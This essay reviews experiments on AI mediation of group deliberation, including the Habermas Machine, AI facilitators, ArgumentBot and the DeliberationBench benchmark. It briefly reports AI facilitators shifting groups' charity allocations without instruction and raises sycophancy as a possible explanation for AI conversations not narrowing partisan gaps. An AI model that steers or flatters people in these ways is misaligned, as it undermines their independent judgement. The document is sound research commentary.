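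Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without getting any group statement, and their agreement did not change. This shows that the machine did more than pass opinions around, but it is weak evidence about ordinary human deliberation because these people never discussed anything. The groups with human mediators are better evidence. In an exploratory analysis, they converged by a similar amount when the mediator's statement beat the machine's. People may converge because they read a good joint statement, whoever wrote it. If so, an unassisted panel with a skilled drafter could converge just as much.

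A mediator can produce agreement by ignoring the people who disagree. To check for this, the team used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They drew a line from "disagree" to "agree" for each question and found where each opinion and each statement fell on it. They then estimated the weight *w* in

statement = *w* × minority opinion + (1 − *w*) × majority opinion

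Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a line with the minority at 0 and the majority at 10, the first statement would sit at 7.1 and the revised one at 6.4. This is probably because the first statement suits the majority, so most objections come from the minority, and the machine revises the statement in response.

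Having more influence on the wording did not bring the minority more supporters. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26 percent. An organiser who looked only at the statements would think the process had slightly favoured dissenters, but members' own views moved, on average, towards the majority. A comparison between panels needs to record both the recommendations and the members' private answers, since the panels can differ more on one than on the other.

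### A virtual assembly with no second panel

A virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023 was the closest thing to a panel in this work. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lot for such assemblies, found a group of 200 people that resembled the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and used the machine on nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would have. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

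| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move. The groups worked separately but moved the same way, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that deliberation brought out a shared view. However, the groups also had the same mediator, which could explain why they moved the same way.

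The team tested whether the machine's statements had swayed participants. For each group and question, they counted the statements that leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion, then checked whether groups with more such statements moved further towards "agree". The link was weak and could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). Because the test compares groups that saw more slanted statements with groups that saw fewer, it would miss a slant that reached every group equally. It would also miss a statement that took a middling position but gave better reasons for one side. A second assembly of 200 people with human mediators would have been a much more direct test. If support for easier asylum had risen by 12 points there too, the machine would be an unlikely cause.

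### The designers' later assessment

Much of the same team wrote *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from what Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, calls a trilemma. A democratic process can hardly include everyone, give everyone an equal say and have everyone think carefully at the same time. Elections achieve the first two and deliberative polls the last two. AI mediation might ease the trade-off because it could in principle handle far more people than a human mediator can.

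They suggest doing this in stages. A town of 1,000 could split into 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table. It would then treat each table as one member of a larger group of ten, and finally combine the ten larger groups. Residents could check their own table's statement for invented opinions, which would be hard to do with a summary of 1,000 people's views. The same method would work with human rapporteurs, though slowly, so it might let an unassisted process grow to a size that a single human mediator could not handle.

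Using AI mediation at scale could create further problems. A system designed to win the endorsement of thousands of people may produce short, bland statements. The predicting model may also misrepresent the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, much as a confusing ballot misrecords votes. And people could misstate their opinions to sway the result. Participants had little reason to do this in the experiments, because nothing depended on the outcome. Tessler and colleagues (2026) leave open whether people would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes are real.

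They also acknowledge that people who never meet miss the trust and empathy that talking face to face can build, which may help people accept a decision and carry it out later. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the original experiments, similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. If an unassisted panel met in person and Habermas Machine users did not, any difference in results could come from the meeting rather than the AI. A clean comparison would require that both panels meet in person or that neither does.

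### Moderators in live deliberations

In a deliberative poll, a moderator mainly keeps the conversation going and makes sure that everyone can speak. Stanford University's online platform can do this automatically. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 comparison by Gelauff and others, in which participants in automated and human-moderated discussions were about equally likely to say that the small groups were valuable and had considered opposing arguments.

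This is better evidence on moderation than the Habermas Machine provides, because the participants talked to one another. It suggests that organisers can automate the running of a meeting without members finding it worse. But the ratings measure how the discussion felt to members, and two panels can be equally pleased and still reach different conclusions.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes another platform, which involves a person in most AI interventions in live discussions. Its software flags messages that may be toxic, and a human supervisor decides whether to step in. AI can also help draft agendas for experts to check. These uses are cautious, but a panel that bans AI output would still have to turn them off, since an agenda shapes what members talk about.

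Tests inside real assemblies, like the German one that gave its members a chatbot, have the advantage of involving ordinary citizens in a real task. But measuring divergence would require a second assembly on the same question without AI, which would roughly double the cost. Small online experiments are much cheaper, which is probably one reason most of the randomised evidence comes from them.

### AI before the discussion, people during it

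One of these experiments used AI only to help people prepare for the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,173 Americans, who formed 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work or study to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition.

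For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Others wrote answers to the same questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The members of each group then chatted by text for ten minutes with no AI present.

The researchers scored the messages with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed to rate political debate. Messages earn points for things like backing a demand with reasons, treating counterarguments with respect and looking for a compromise. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. The first difference means that about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median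 video group. There was no detectable difference between the groups that had reflected alone and those that had watched the video.

The benefit over the video was 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed at the start, while like-minded groups gained almost nothing. Reflecting alone also left people with slightly more extreme views than watching the video did. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory that people who reason alone mostly look for arguments that support their own side, and suggests that private writing time is not enough to prepare an unassisted panel. A human partner who asked the same questions might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

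Google's Gemma model both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher marks to arguments it had drawn out of people or phrasing they had picked up from it. Li and colleagues had a second Google model rescore every message, and the two models' group scores had a correlation of 0.88. Human raters scored 108 messages, and their totals had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's, so Gemma was measuring something that people also recognise. But the human sample had only 36 messages from each arm, which is too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. That takes about 160 per arm, even if every message is independent. The lead over solitary reflection also falls just short of statistical significance when each group member counts equally, instead of each message.

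The effect on opinions depends on when it is measured. This table shows how many people changed their answer on a seven-point scale before the discussion, and how far the average person moved before the discussion and over the whole experiment.

| Preparation | Changed their answer before the discussion | Average movement before the discussion (points) | Average movement overall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
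| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The chatbot users changed their minds earlier than the others, but no more by the end. Organisers would conclude that AI had influenced members if they surveyed them only before the discussion, but would find no effect if they surveyed them only afterwards. Li and colleagues also found no difference in the direction of change, which matters because people can be steered in opposite directions and still move equally far. In every arm, people moved on average towards opposing facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement.

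That is encouraging for this chatbot, which was instructed not to argue for either side, praise the user's view or write more than two or three sentences at a time. Li and colleagues note that an ordinary commercial assistant, which is designed to answer questions, may behave differently. They also warn that even a carefully neutral AI might steer people in ways their experiment did not detect.

### The same agreement, a different decision

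*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most troubling for an organiser who relies on a single measure of success. It gave 879 people a say in how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time for five minutes. Each member privately divided a budget before and after the discussion, and the groups that agreed most had the most influence on the final payout.

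In the main study, 225 groups each did one round without a facilitator and two with AI facilitators, in random order. One AI facilitator summarised what people had said. The other used a list of common failures, such as agreeing too soon or not giving reasons, and stepped in when it detected one.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. The median agreement score was 91 out of 100 after the first discussion, which left little room for it to rise. Even so, participants clearly preferred having a facilitator when they chose their favourite round at the end.

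Many of them said that the AI had made sure everyone was heard. But the transcripts show no consistent change in how evenly people took part, and the three humans together sent slightly fewer messages with AI (14 per round, versus 15 without). The summarising facilitator wrote about 186 words per round, more than the three humans combined. In ratings given straight after each round, people felt no more heard with AI than without (about 4.4 and 4.5 out of 5). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" and suggest that part of the preference may be due to novelty.

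The AI facilitators affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that looked for failures than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. The larger drop is about a sixth of the 33% that a charity receives on average in a three-way split. Nobody had told the AI to disfavour the charity. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators kept repeating splits members had proposed, which may have turned one person's unusual suggestion into a reference point for everyone.

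The researchers found this shift in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. With nine charities and two facilitators there are 18 comparisons, and about one would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone. The shift was significant at a much stricter level (p < 0.001), but the result rests on only about 75 groups in each condition. Members of a group also end up with very similar answers, so a test that treats those answers as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

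It is also unclear whether the AI caused the effect or whether any facilitator would have. A person who kept reading out members' proposals might have had the same effect, and the experiment had no human facilitators for comparison. Parisi and colleagues chose not to include any because groups rarely hire a professional for a five-minute meeting. Citizens' assemblies do hire professional facilitators, so their organisers should compare AI with them. They should also compare the panels' answers question by question, since overall agreement and satisfaction can stay the same while a particular decision changes.

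### A bot that supplies missing arguments

AI might help a group by adding ideas that its members have missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK, that tested a program called ArgumentBot. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with this list, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

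In the first experiment, groups with the bot made 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups without the bot averaged 15.4, and groups with it averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on whether the bot appeared as a moderator or an ordinary participant and whether its name revealed that it was an AI. The bot worked best as a moderator, and the AI label made no significant difference.

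The gain is smaller than it looks because of how the researchers counted arguments. They excluded the bot's own messages but included a member's repetition of any of its three suggestions. They also counted only arguments on the list that the bot drew from, so an original point that no expert had thought of was left out. This scoring favours the assisted panel, since its bot supplied arguments from the same list. To compare how much each panel considered, it would be better to have judges who have not seen the AI's material read both transcripts.

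In the second experiment, people rated the discussion as less representative of different views in three of the four versions with the bot, and in all four they felt that members had a less equal chance to contribute. Yet the range of arguments grew with the bot, and participation was no less balanced. In the charity study, by contrast, people credited the AI with making the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts didn't show this. Members' impressions seem to be a poor guide to how AI affects a discussion.

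Much of ArgumentBot's contribution also came from people, who had compiled the list and written the explanations. The software only tracked what the group had left out, which a human moderator with the same list could do at a single table. An unassisted panel with such a moderator could therefore get much of the benefit, which would make its comparison with an AI-assisted panel fairer.

### Who would agree to take part

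These experiments included only people who had agreed to take part, and AI may deter others from doing so. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people who resembled the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. In three descriptions, chosen at random, AI did the task, and in the other three, people did. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

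Interest was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) when AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations), so the "AI penalty" was fairly small. It was close to zero among people who thought AI benefits society and larger among those who worried about its risks. People also objected more to AI organising and summarising arguments, which researchers consider one of its most promising uses, than to AI checking facts.

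Nobody in this survey deliberated, with or without AI. The charity study suggests that people may warm to an AI facilitator once they have used one, but as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out, invited citizens have to decide whether to take part before they try it. Expressing less interest in a survey is also easier than turning down an actual invitation. Attitudes may have changed since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch collected the data in February 2025.

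The penalty makes it harder to compare panels, adding to the problem METR had with programmers who would not give up AI. People who distrust AI may also refuse to take part, for fear of being assigned to the assisted panel, so both panels could lack the people with the strongest feelings about AI. Organisers could at least find out how many are missing by asking everyone they invite, including those who refuse, a few questions about how they use and view AI.

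### Judging the conclusions

The comparisons differ in what they set AI against and what they measured.

| Experiment | Alternative to the AI | Time with the group or its statements | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, mediator test | A trained amateur's statement | One session | Which statement people preferred |
| Habermas Machine, virtual assembly | None | Three hours over three weeks | Agreement and change of opinion |
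| Li and colleagues | Writing alone, or a video | 10 minutes | Quality of discussion |
| Parisi and colleagues | No facilitator | 5 minutes per round | Agreement |
| ArgumentBot | No bot | 10 minutes | Number of arguments |

None of these outcomes shows that a group reached a better conclusion. A group of five that splits three to two in favour of a bad policy can end up backing it unanimously. People can give more reasons and show more respect for their opponents while relying on false information. The number of arguments can rise because someone added weak ones. If an assisted panel did better on every measure in the table, its organisers would know that members liked the process and discussed the question well, but not whether to trust its answer over the unassisted panel's.

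Researchers could test the factual side of deliberation more directly by asking groups to predict the results of a policy trial before they are released, or by giving each member only some of the relevant facts, so that the group must pool them to find the best option. Either test would show whether AI helps groups reach correct answers to questions that have them.

Short experiments also can't show the effects of months of AI advice. Someone who meets an AI mediator once may hardly notice its tendencies, but an assembly that used one for a year might gradually leave the drafting to it and stop objecting. The eight-week experiment on universal basic income followed people for longer, but they did not deliberate as a group. A version of Li and colleagues' experiment in which the same groups met monthly for a year would help.

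No such test would settle whether a country should admit more asylum seekers or how much it owes to future generations, because the answers depend partly on values. One way to judge AI's influence on people's views about such questions is to compare it with how opinions shifted in past deliberative polls, as the DeliberationBench benchmark does.

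## Using past deliberative polls to judge AI influence

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls and has records of how people's opinions shifted after balanced briefing and discussion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses some of those shifts as a yardstick for AI influence. If talking to an AI model shifts opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, that is some reassurance about the model's influence, while a shift in the opposite direction may mean something is wrong. The benchmark is the closest thing anyone has built to a working human baseline.

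A deliberative poll is an appealing baseline partly because people who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree on a fair way to think about one. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people in a deliberative poll learn facts they lacked, hear from opponents and change their minds mainly for reasons they endorse. If they are right, deliberative polling is close to the opposite of steering people toward a particular view.

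### How the comparison works

The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls.

| Poll | US participants | Subject | Proposals used |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets and energy sources | 12 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Voting rules | 8 |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How chatbots should behave | 36 |

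The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person one of 12 topics, such as tax reform. Participants rated the proposals on that topic from 0 to 10. Three quarters, chosen at random, then discussed the topic with one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The rest, a control group, talked to a model about travel. Afterwards everyone rated the proposals again.

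In the policy conversations, the models' only standing instruction was to hide their name and maker. A suggested opening message asked them to act as a discussion partner, and nobody told them to persuade. The conversations lasted about 10 minutes on average. The researchers then checked whether the proposals that gained the most support in the polls also gained the most after people talked to an AI.

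### Similar shifts, but no narrowing of differences

On the whole they did, and the link was statistically significant for both the 29 political proposals (p = 0.02) and the 36 chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). It also held when the researchers separated people by party or by initial views. The travel group showed no significant link for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

The six models had much the same effect, although people rated GPT-5 well below the others on several measures. The similar effects suggest that none of the models was an outlier in its influence, but all six could still share a slant.

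Ten minutes with a chatbot had effects similar to those of a much longer event with expert panels, most likely because both gave people many of the same facts and arguments. The polls' published results may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the similarity less impressive.

Opinions moved closer together in the polls but not in the AI conversations. The spread of opinion (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but with AI it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with AI (up 0.03, p = 0.71).

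A deliberative poll and a conversation with an AI can shift average opinion by the same amount even if only one of them changes the gap between parties. Suppose average support starts at 7 among Democrats and 3 among Republicans. In the poll, Democrats stay at 7 and Republicans rise to 4. After talking to an AI, both groups rise by half a point. If the parties are equal in size, overall support rises by half a point either way, but the gap narrows from 4 points to 3 in the poll and stays at 4 with the AI.

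Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, though they did not test this. A simpler explanation may be that the people who talked to an AI never met anyone from the other party.

The contrast in spread may also be weaker than it looks. The increase after discussing the topic with AI was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), and opinions tend to bunch together when people just take a survey twice. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2023 forum across all four countries where it took place. On the median question, the variance of opinion fell by 9.3 percent among people who deliberated and by 5.8 percent in a control group that only answered the two surveys. More than half of the narrowing might therefore have happened without any deliberation. In an earlier poll covering 32 countries,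 opinions were more spread out after deliberation on 28 of 71 questions, so a wider spread isn't in itself a sign of bad influence.

### How noise hides agreement

The shifts in the polls and in the AI experiment both come from samples of people, and random error in either set weakens the correlation between them. The reliability of a set of shifts is the share of the variation between proposals that reflects real differences and not chance. If the errors in the two sets are independent,

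observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of poll shifts × reliability of AI shifts)

If the true correlation between the poll shifts and the AI shifts is 0.7, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of 0.7 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.38. The drop from 0.7 to 0.38 comes from noise, but someone who saw only the lower figure might conclude that AI influence bears little resemblance to deliberation.

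The results of the 2023 forum, which supplied more than half of the proposals, were probably quite noisy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared the change among participants with the change in the control group on 36 proposals. In the United States, the two differed significantly on only four proposals, and chance alone would produce about two. The largest difference was on whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without informing them. Support fell by 0.97 points among participants, but it also fell by about 0.37 points in the control group, who had only taken the surveys. DeliberationBench appears to use the raw changes, which would attribute the full 0.97-point fall to deliberation.

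Noise also makes the result from the travel group harder to interpret. That group had about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 who discussed it, so random error in its average shifts had roughly three times the variance. In the example above, this would cut the reliability of the AI shifts from 0.6 to 0.33 and the expected correlation from 0.38 to 0.29. With 29 proposals, a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real link in the travel group. A direct test of whether the link was stronger among people who discussed the topic would be more convincing.

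The proposals also overlap. Three of the 29 political ones concern ranked-choice voting, in local, state and congressional elections, and someone who changes their mind about one will probably change it about all three. A test that treats them as independent evidence will overstate the certainty of the link.

### What a correlation can miss

Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee that AI moved people in the same direction as deliberation did. Suppose support for three proposals shifted by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points in a deliberative poll, and by +0.5, +1 and +1.5 points after people talked to an AI. The correlation is 1, but the AI raised support for all three proposals, including the one that lost support in the poll. An adviser that made every proposal sound sensible could produce this pattern. Researchers should therefore also compare the size and direction of each shift.

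Average shifts also don't show who moved. If one person goes from 2 to 8 and another from 8 to 2, the average and the spread stay the same, although both people have changed their minds. Goyal and colleagues measure such reshuffling with Kendall's τ, which is based on whether the more supportive person in each pair is still the more supportive one afterwards. A value of 1 means that no pair changed order, and 0 means that as many pairs changed order as kept it.

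In the 2023 forum, the median τ was 0.33 among people who deliberated and 0.39 in the control group. On 41 of 44 questions, τ was lower in the group that deliberated, so deliberation seems to reshuffle opinions more than retaking a survey does. Applying the same measure to AI conversations would help show whether people were reconsidering their views or all moving the same way.

### Whether deliberative polls are a fair standard

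These comparisons matter only if deliberative polls influence people in a legitimate way. Mansbridge (2010), in *Deliberative Polling as the Gold Standard*, argues that other mini-publics should be judged against deliberative polls, largely because the polls' organisers try harder to recruit a random sample. But the 2023 forum recruited from a polling company's opt-in panel, and fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed took part. The organisers weighted the results by age, gender and education, among other things, but that can't correct for participants being more willing than most people to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

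People often worry that members of a discussion group will simply conform, become more extreme or adopt the views of the most privileged members. *Deliberative Distortions?* looked for these patterns in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, and found that none was strong or routine. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, also concluded that deliberative polling does not bias or polarise opinion, though Fishkin is not a neutral judge because he invented the method.

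Deliberative polls might still favour one side politically. The legal scholar Richard Posner suspected the movement behind them of "a power grab by the articulate class". In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) examined 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly in polls in several countries. These statements are unrelated to DeliberationBench's 65 proposals. People tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions. However, the sample was small and left out every statement on which opinion had not changed significantly. The shifts were also strongest on factual statements, so people may just have learned something.

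A political lean in the polls would be a serious problem for the benchmark if AI models leaned the same way. Deliberation and AI would then both raise support for proposals such as wealth taxes and wind power, and their effects would be positively correlated even if neither influence was legitimate. Researchers could check for this by sorting the proposals by political direction, as Gastil and colleagues did, and testing whether the correlation holds separately among left-leaning and right-leaning proposals.

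It would also help to know why people in deliberative polls change their minds. Goyal and colleagues studied this in a 2021 event with 617 participants, using AI to score 6,232 statements from the discussions. Groups whose members spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further towards it, and so did the members of those groups who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples or anecdotes. This is consistent with reasons persuading people, but a vivid anecdote can be a bad reason, and conformity would also move people towards the views expressed in their group.

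Someone also has to choose what goes into the briefings, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this neutrally. An advisory committee vetted the briefings for the 2023 forum, but Meta, which makes chatbots, helped to run the forum and chose the four countries. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta credits the results with shaping its AI products. Its own model, Llama, could therefore match the benchmark partly because its designers had seen those results. There is no sign of this so far, since Llama had about the same influence as its rivals.

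The polls may not be a valid standard outside the country where they were held. DeliberationBench uses only American data, and opinions in the other countries in the 2023 forum did not always shift in the same direction. One proposal would let people use chatbots to help with their relationships without telling the other person. Relative to the control groups, support fell by 0.73 points in Brazil and rose by 0.45 in Germany. A chatbot that shifted opinion in the same direction in both countries would therefore match the effect of deliberation in only one of them.

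Differences between samples from the same country could matter too. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explicitly assume that a different random sample of the public would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way. Running the same poll twice with separate samples would test this assumption and give an estimate of how reliable the poll shifts are.

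### An archive that goes out of date

The 2019 and 2021 polls, which supplied 21 of the 65 proposals, took place before ChatGPT existed, so it can't have influenced them. The 2023 forum was more exposed to AI. Almost 60 percent of its American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, and over 70 percent had by the end, because some tried a chatbot after receiving their invitation. Stanford's automated moderator also ran the small groups. The moderator did not supply the briefings, but a strict ban on automation would exclude it.

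Old polls become less useful as the facts change. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other subjects because too much had changed since the last poll. Questions about AI go out of date especially fast. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), by October 2024 the technology had already moved on from chatbots to agents, which act on a user's behalf.

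New polls can keep the benchmark current. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a state law on AI. But contamination by AI is harder to avoid in new polls, so organisers have to choose between an uncontaminated record that is becoming outdated and a newer one that may be contaminated. For slow-moving questions, such as how much to sacrifice for people born in 200 years, an old poll could stay useful for decades. None of the 65 proposals concerns such a question, so anyone who wants a record of unassisted deliberation on one should probably start collecting it soon.

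Comparing only the shifts in opinion can mislead, even when the facts have hardly changed. Suppose a 2019 deliberative poll raised support for a policy from 50 to 60 out of 100. Years of AI advice then raise the public's starting point to 58, and a conversation with an AI raises it to 60. The AI shift is a fifth as large as the poll's, although support ends at the same level. If the starting point had instead risen to 60 and the conversation had raised it to 70, the shifts would match, but final support would be 10 points higher. Researchers should therefore compare final opinions too, though public opinion also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

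### When the AI may be right

An AI adviser might also shift opinions differently than an old poll did because the AI's influence is better. Suppose a 2021 briefing said hydrogen would soon be cheap, and later projects showed that it wouldn't be. An AI with the newer figures would reduce support for hydrogen where the poll had raised it, and would score worse on the benchmark as a result. An AI could also score well by moving people in the same direction as the poll through false claims or by leaving out one side.

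For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls. They treat a near-zero or negative correlation as a warning and recommend investigating large disagreements individually, especially any that benefit the company that made the model. They also want separate tests of whether a model leaves people with accurate beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly. The evidence seems to support using the polls to help detect drift, but not to set a standard of correctness.

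Testing every new model on thousands of people would be expensive, so the team plans to have AI simulate the users and to recruit people only when the simulation shows something unusual. It intends to check the simulations against data from real experiments first. *Can LLMs deliberate?* gives some reason for caution. Its groups of simulated participants expressed a much narrower range of perspectives than human groups (6.5 against 18.8 on the study's measure), and their views moved apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together. Simulating a user who talks to one chatbot is easier than simulating a group discussion, but the simulated user may still fail to react as a person would to a slanted argument. The team should therefore also recruit people to test a random selection of the models that pass the simulation.

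## Levels of assistance between none and full

Suppose support for a proposal ends at 50 out of 100 in a panel without AI and at 62 in a panel with the best model available. The organisers know that the AI raised support by about 12 points, but not whether a good library would have done the same. Assisted members may have learned more facts or spent longer on the question. The AI may also have challenged their reasoning, supplied an argument that only a very capable adviser would think of, or passed on its own opinion. The organisers should improve the briefing if members lacked facts but be wary of the model if members picked up its opinion, so they need to compare more than two levels of assistance to tell these causes apart.

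### A ladder of six rungs

An experiment could give each group all the help the previous group had, plus one more kind. No published experiment appears to have tested the full series on one question, but several have tested parts of it.

| Rung | What the group gets | What the step up to it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No aid | Only the briefing that every group reads | (starting point) |
| 2. Written prompts | A printed list of questions to think through | Time and structure |
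| 3. Library or search engine | Sources that members find and read for themselves | Information |
| 4. Question-only AI | An AI that asks about members' answers but offers no facts or views | Questioning that responds to the person |
| 5. Older or weaker model | An AI that also gives facts, arguments and advice | The AI's choice of facts and arguments, and its advice |
| 6. Frontier model | One of the most capable models available | Capability, and anything else that differs between the two models |

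The steps measure these things only if everything else stays the same. Every group should spend the same amount of time on the question, or each step will partly measure the effect of differences in time. The question-only AI should run on the same model as rung 5, so that the two AIs are equally capable and differ only in what they are allowed to do.

Members also shouldn't know which model they have. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), 112 people answered questions about a flight manual using a chatbot of one of three sizes, without knowing which. The manual was open beside the chat window, and after each question people reported whether they had used it, the chatbot, both or neither. Panel organisers would need a similar record, because members with a chatbot may never open the library, in which case the AI would be replacing the library rather than adding to it.

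An extra arm with a human adviser would be useful because it separates the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of talking to anyone. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of adviser changed the donations, though with about 150 people per arm the experiment could have missed a small effect.

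### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show average final support, out of 100, for setting aside 1 percent of tax revenue for people who will live 200 years from now. Each column shows the results organisers might see if one cause explained most of the gap. The last row shows results for a second frontier model, from a different developer.

| Group | Information | Capability | One model's leaning |
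|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Written prompts | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Library | 60 | 52 | 52 |
| Question-only AI | 60 | 53 | 53 |
| Older model | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| Frontier model | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Second frontier model | 61 | 62 | 54 |

An experiment with only the no-aid and frontier groups would show the same 12-point gap in every column. In the first column, most of the gap appears as soon as members can look things up, so the briefing probably left out something important, which the organisers could add for everyone.

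In the second column, support jumps with both frontier models and in no other condition. The organisers could print the arguments those models gave, have experts check them, and give them to a new group that otherwise has only the library. If support in that group also reached about 62, the arguments probably caused the jump. If it stayed near 52, something about the conversation itself was moving people, and steering would be a more likely explanation.

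In the third column, only one of the two frontier models changes people's views much. That model may be biased, or it may have produced a good argument that the other did not, so the organisers should read the output people saw from both models.

Real results would be much noisier. With a standard deviation of 25, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point step between levels takes about 610 people per arm. Adjusting for starting answers reduces this to about 220 if their correlation with final answers is 0.8. Six arms would then need about 1,300 people, and more if they deliberated in groups. The best design is probably to test every level online with individuals, then hold panels only at the levels with interesting results.

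### How much a search engine explains

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with internet search (rung 3). In the study, 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the changes were almost the same size in each group. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search users about 20.

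Researching a topic also moved people towards progressive views on it, and again the chatbots and the search engine had similar effects. Without a search arm in the experiment, readers would probably have blamed the chatbots for this shift. Search results can be slanted too, but this pattern would give an organiser little reason to suspect the AI in particular.

The evidence that the two methods are equivalent is weaker than Luettgau and colleagues suggest. They decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale would be negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13, and took the fact that this interval contains the whole negligible range as evidence of equivalence. The usual test requires the interval to fall within the negligible range. Their data are compatible with a chatbot advantage of 0.13, half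 the average benefit of doing research (0.26).

In another experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to what people believed. This is surprising given how far AI moves people in persuasion experiments. One possible reason is that the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the averages.

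Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also included a group with no help. People who used ChatGPT to learn about crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than that group, but on most measures they did about as well as people who used Google. The first column of the invented example shows roughly the same pattern.

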